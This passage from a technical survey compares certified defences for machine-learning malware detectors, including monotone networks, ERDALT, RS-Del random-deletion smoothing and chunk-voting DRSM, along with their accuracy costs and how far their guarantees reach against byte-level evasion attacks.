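Gimenez and colleagues give an example of the last kind. An attacker might replace calls to the function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises the other. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone classifier can use the sum safely.

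### Monotone classifiers on unsuitable features

Gimenez and colleagues designed the detector ERDALT to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer is linear, and training penalises it whenever a known attack lowers one of its outputs. A monotone network then uses those outputs to classify the file. They trained ERDALT with 1,033 altered files and compared it with other networks on the hand-made EMBER features. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malware samples, limiting each attack to 60 seconds.

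| Network | AUC | Samples that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary, with learned linear layer | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotone, with learned linear layer (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The monotone network without the linear layer was less accurate and easier to evade than the ordinary one. Many EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of each byte value in the file, so an attacker can lower them by adding other bytes. A monotone classifier gives no protection against this. This experiment is the closest to a test of whether the constraint or the input is at fault, and it suggests that the input is.

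ERDALT is not certified against new attacks, because it learns only from attacks in its training data. Resisting all the attacks in this test doesn't prove that a detector is robust. An ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees with no monotonicity constraint, resisted all of them after the researchers removed every feature that a known attack had lowered, and its AUC was 95.2%.

Gimenez and colleagues also selected 40 features by hand that are hard for an attacker to reduce, such as the number of sections and imported functions. A monotone network on these features resisted every attack, as the theory predicts, but its AUC was only 69.0%. An ordinary network on the same features also resisted every attack and had an AUC of 89.9%. The constraint therefore lowered AUC by 20.9 points without improving robustness to the tested attacks, though only the monotone network has a guarantee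 against attacks outside the test.

### Certificates from random deletion

Smoothing combines a detector's verdicts on many partial versions of a file and does not restrict the detector's weights. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to MalConv by deleting bytes at random.

RS-Del deletes each byte of a file independently with probability p, for example 99.5%, and passes the remaining bytes to a MalConv model trained on files shortened the same way. It repeats this many times and flags the file when μ, the share of shortened versions that MalConv flags, is above a threshold, normally one half.

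A certificate is a guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict on a particular file. For insertions the reasoning is short. If an attacker inserts r bytes anywhere in the file, random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ. The remaining bytes are then a shortened version of the original file, which MalConv flags with probability μ. The new share of malicious verdicts is therefore at least pʳμ, and the file stays flagged as long as

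pʳμ ≥ ½

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.98, the certificate covers up to 134 inserted bytes. (Huang and colleagues' table of formulas counts the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so an attacker's insertions appear there as deletions.)

If the attacker can also delete and replace bytes, the condition becomes μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½. In the same example, this covers 130 changes of any kind. Because RS-Del estimates μ from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability. Certifying each file takes on the order of a thousand runs of MalConv.

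| Collection | Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | None | 98.9% | None |
| Public sources | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VirusTotal | None | 98.9% | None |
| VirusTotal | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VirusTotal | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

On the public collection, with 99.5% of bytes deleted, 91% of the test files got a correct verdict that no change of up to 128 bytes could alter. The method reduced accuracy far more on the VirusTotal files, where guaranteeing verdicts against changes of up to 68 bytes lowered it by 12 percentage points.

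A better base detector could hardly extend the certificates. Even if MalConv flagged every shortened version, RS-Del could certify at most 138 changes when deleting 99.5% of bytes, and the median is already 137. Larger certificates require either more deletion, which reduces accuracy, or a lower threshold for flagging files. Huang and colleagues raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes by lowering the threshold, without losing accuracy. The formula implies that RS-Del then flags a file when only about 5% of its shortened versions look malicious. Benign files get weaker certificates as a result, but this matters little if nobody wants to make them look malicious.

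These sizes cover some real attacks. The attack on the MS-DOS header in the previous section changed at most 58 bytes, so it cannot succeed on a file whose certificate covers that many. Append attacks usually exceed the limit. The payload in Kreuk and colleagues' attack had at least 500 bytes, and random deletion at 99.5% removes all of a 500-byte payload only about 8% of the time.

An attack larger than the certified size may still fail. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and RS-Del had the lowest evasion rate for four of them. RS-Del reduced the evasion rate by 20 percentage points against Lucas and colleagues' method of moving code within a file.

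### Certificates from voting on chunks

Saha and colleagues developed DRSM by adapting another form of smoothing, de-randomized smoothing, to MalConv. As Huang and colleagues describe it, DRSM splits a file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each one separately and combines the verdicts. The certificate covers changes to one continuous stretch of bytes, called a patch. In their conference slides, Saha and colleagues cite the low accuracy of non-negative MalConv, which they give as 88.36%, as a reason to look for another defence.

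With a simple majority vote, the certificate depends on how many chunks of a file look malicious (m) and how many look benign (b). A change that affects k chunks can reverse at most k votes, so the file stays flagged if m − b > 2k. In an invented example, a file has eight chunks of 256 KB each, and seven look malicious. The margin is six, so the file stays flagged even if an attacker changes any two chunks. A 256 KB patch touches at most two chunks, so the certificate covers a patch of that size anywhere in the file, far more than RS-Del can certify.

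The patch must stay in one place, however. Small edits to three separate chunks would break the guarantee in this example, even if each edit changed only one byte. Inserting a byte near the start shifts the contents of all later chunks. Huang and colleagues argue that few researchers studying malware evasion assume an attacker limited to a patch, and that many published attacks can easily break this assumption.

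A majority vote also flags a program only if most of its chunks look malicious. Many chunks of a malicious program don't look malicious, which had already limited the models that Raff and colleagues trained on separate chunks.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* extends the chunk-based approach to cover inserted content as well as patches. It reports results for MalConv, a later variant and Avast's network. The paper describes its method as the first certified defence of this kind that works with any detector, although RS-Del had already offered certificates for any base detector in 2023. The random-noise experiment in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* also included a smoothed classifier. Good results on random noise don't certify robustness, because an attacker can search for the worst possible change.

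If the number of chunks grows with the file, an attacker can outvote the malicious chunks by appending enough benign ones. A detector could avoid this by flagging a file whenever any chunk looks malicious, which would make it monotone when the attacker adds whole chunks. But its false alarm rate would then grow with the number of chunks. If each benign chunk had a 1% chance of looking malicious, independently of the others, a benign file with 100 chunks would have a 63% chance of being flagged.

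### Unlimited additions or small changes of any kind

The guarantees differ in the kind of change they cover, its size and their cost on unattacked files.

| Method | Changes covered | Maximum size | Cost on unattacked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully non-negative network on raw bytes, with neutral padding | Bytes added at the end | Unlimited | 4.5–4.7 points of accuracy, measured on MalConv+ |
| Mal2GCN+ | More calls and strings in existing functions | Unlimited | 1.0 point of accuracy |
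| MalSets | Added strings | Unlimited | 9.7 points of F1 |
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Any inserted, deleted or replaced bytes | 137 bytes for the median file | 2.4 points of accuracy on the public collection |
| Voting on chunks | A patch, or inserted content in the 2024 version | Depends on chunk size and vote margin | About 2% of accuracy in the 2024 version |

The costs come from different datasets and measures, so they don't rank the methods.

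Adding a section to a Windows program is a problem for both main approaches to raw-byte detection. The guarantee from non-negative weights doesn't cover the few header changes this requires, and the new section can hold far more content than RS-Del can certify.

In principle, a defender could combine the two guarantees by using a fully non-negative MalConv with neutral padding inside RS-Del. Suppose an attacker makes a few changes to the header and appends any amount of content. After random deletion, each version of the file contains what remains of the edited original, followed by what remains of the appended content. The non-negative network flags this version if it flags the first part alone, so the appended content cannot reduce the share of malicious verdicts. RS-Del's certificate covers the header changes if they are few enough.

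None of the papers discussed here tests this combination. The non-negative network would have to recognise malware from about one byte in 200, without using any evidence that a file is benign, so the combination could lose much more accuracy than either defence alone.
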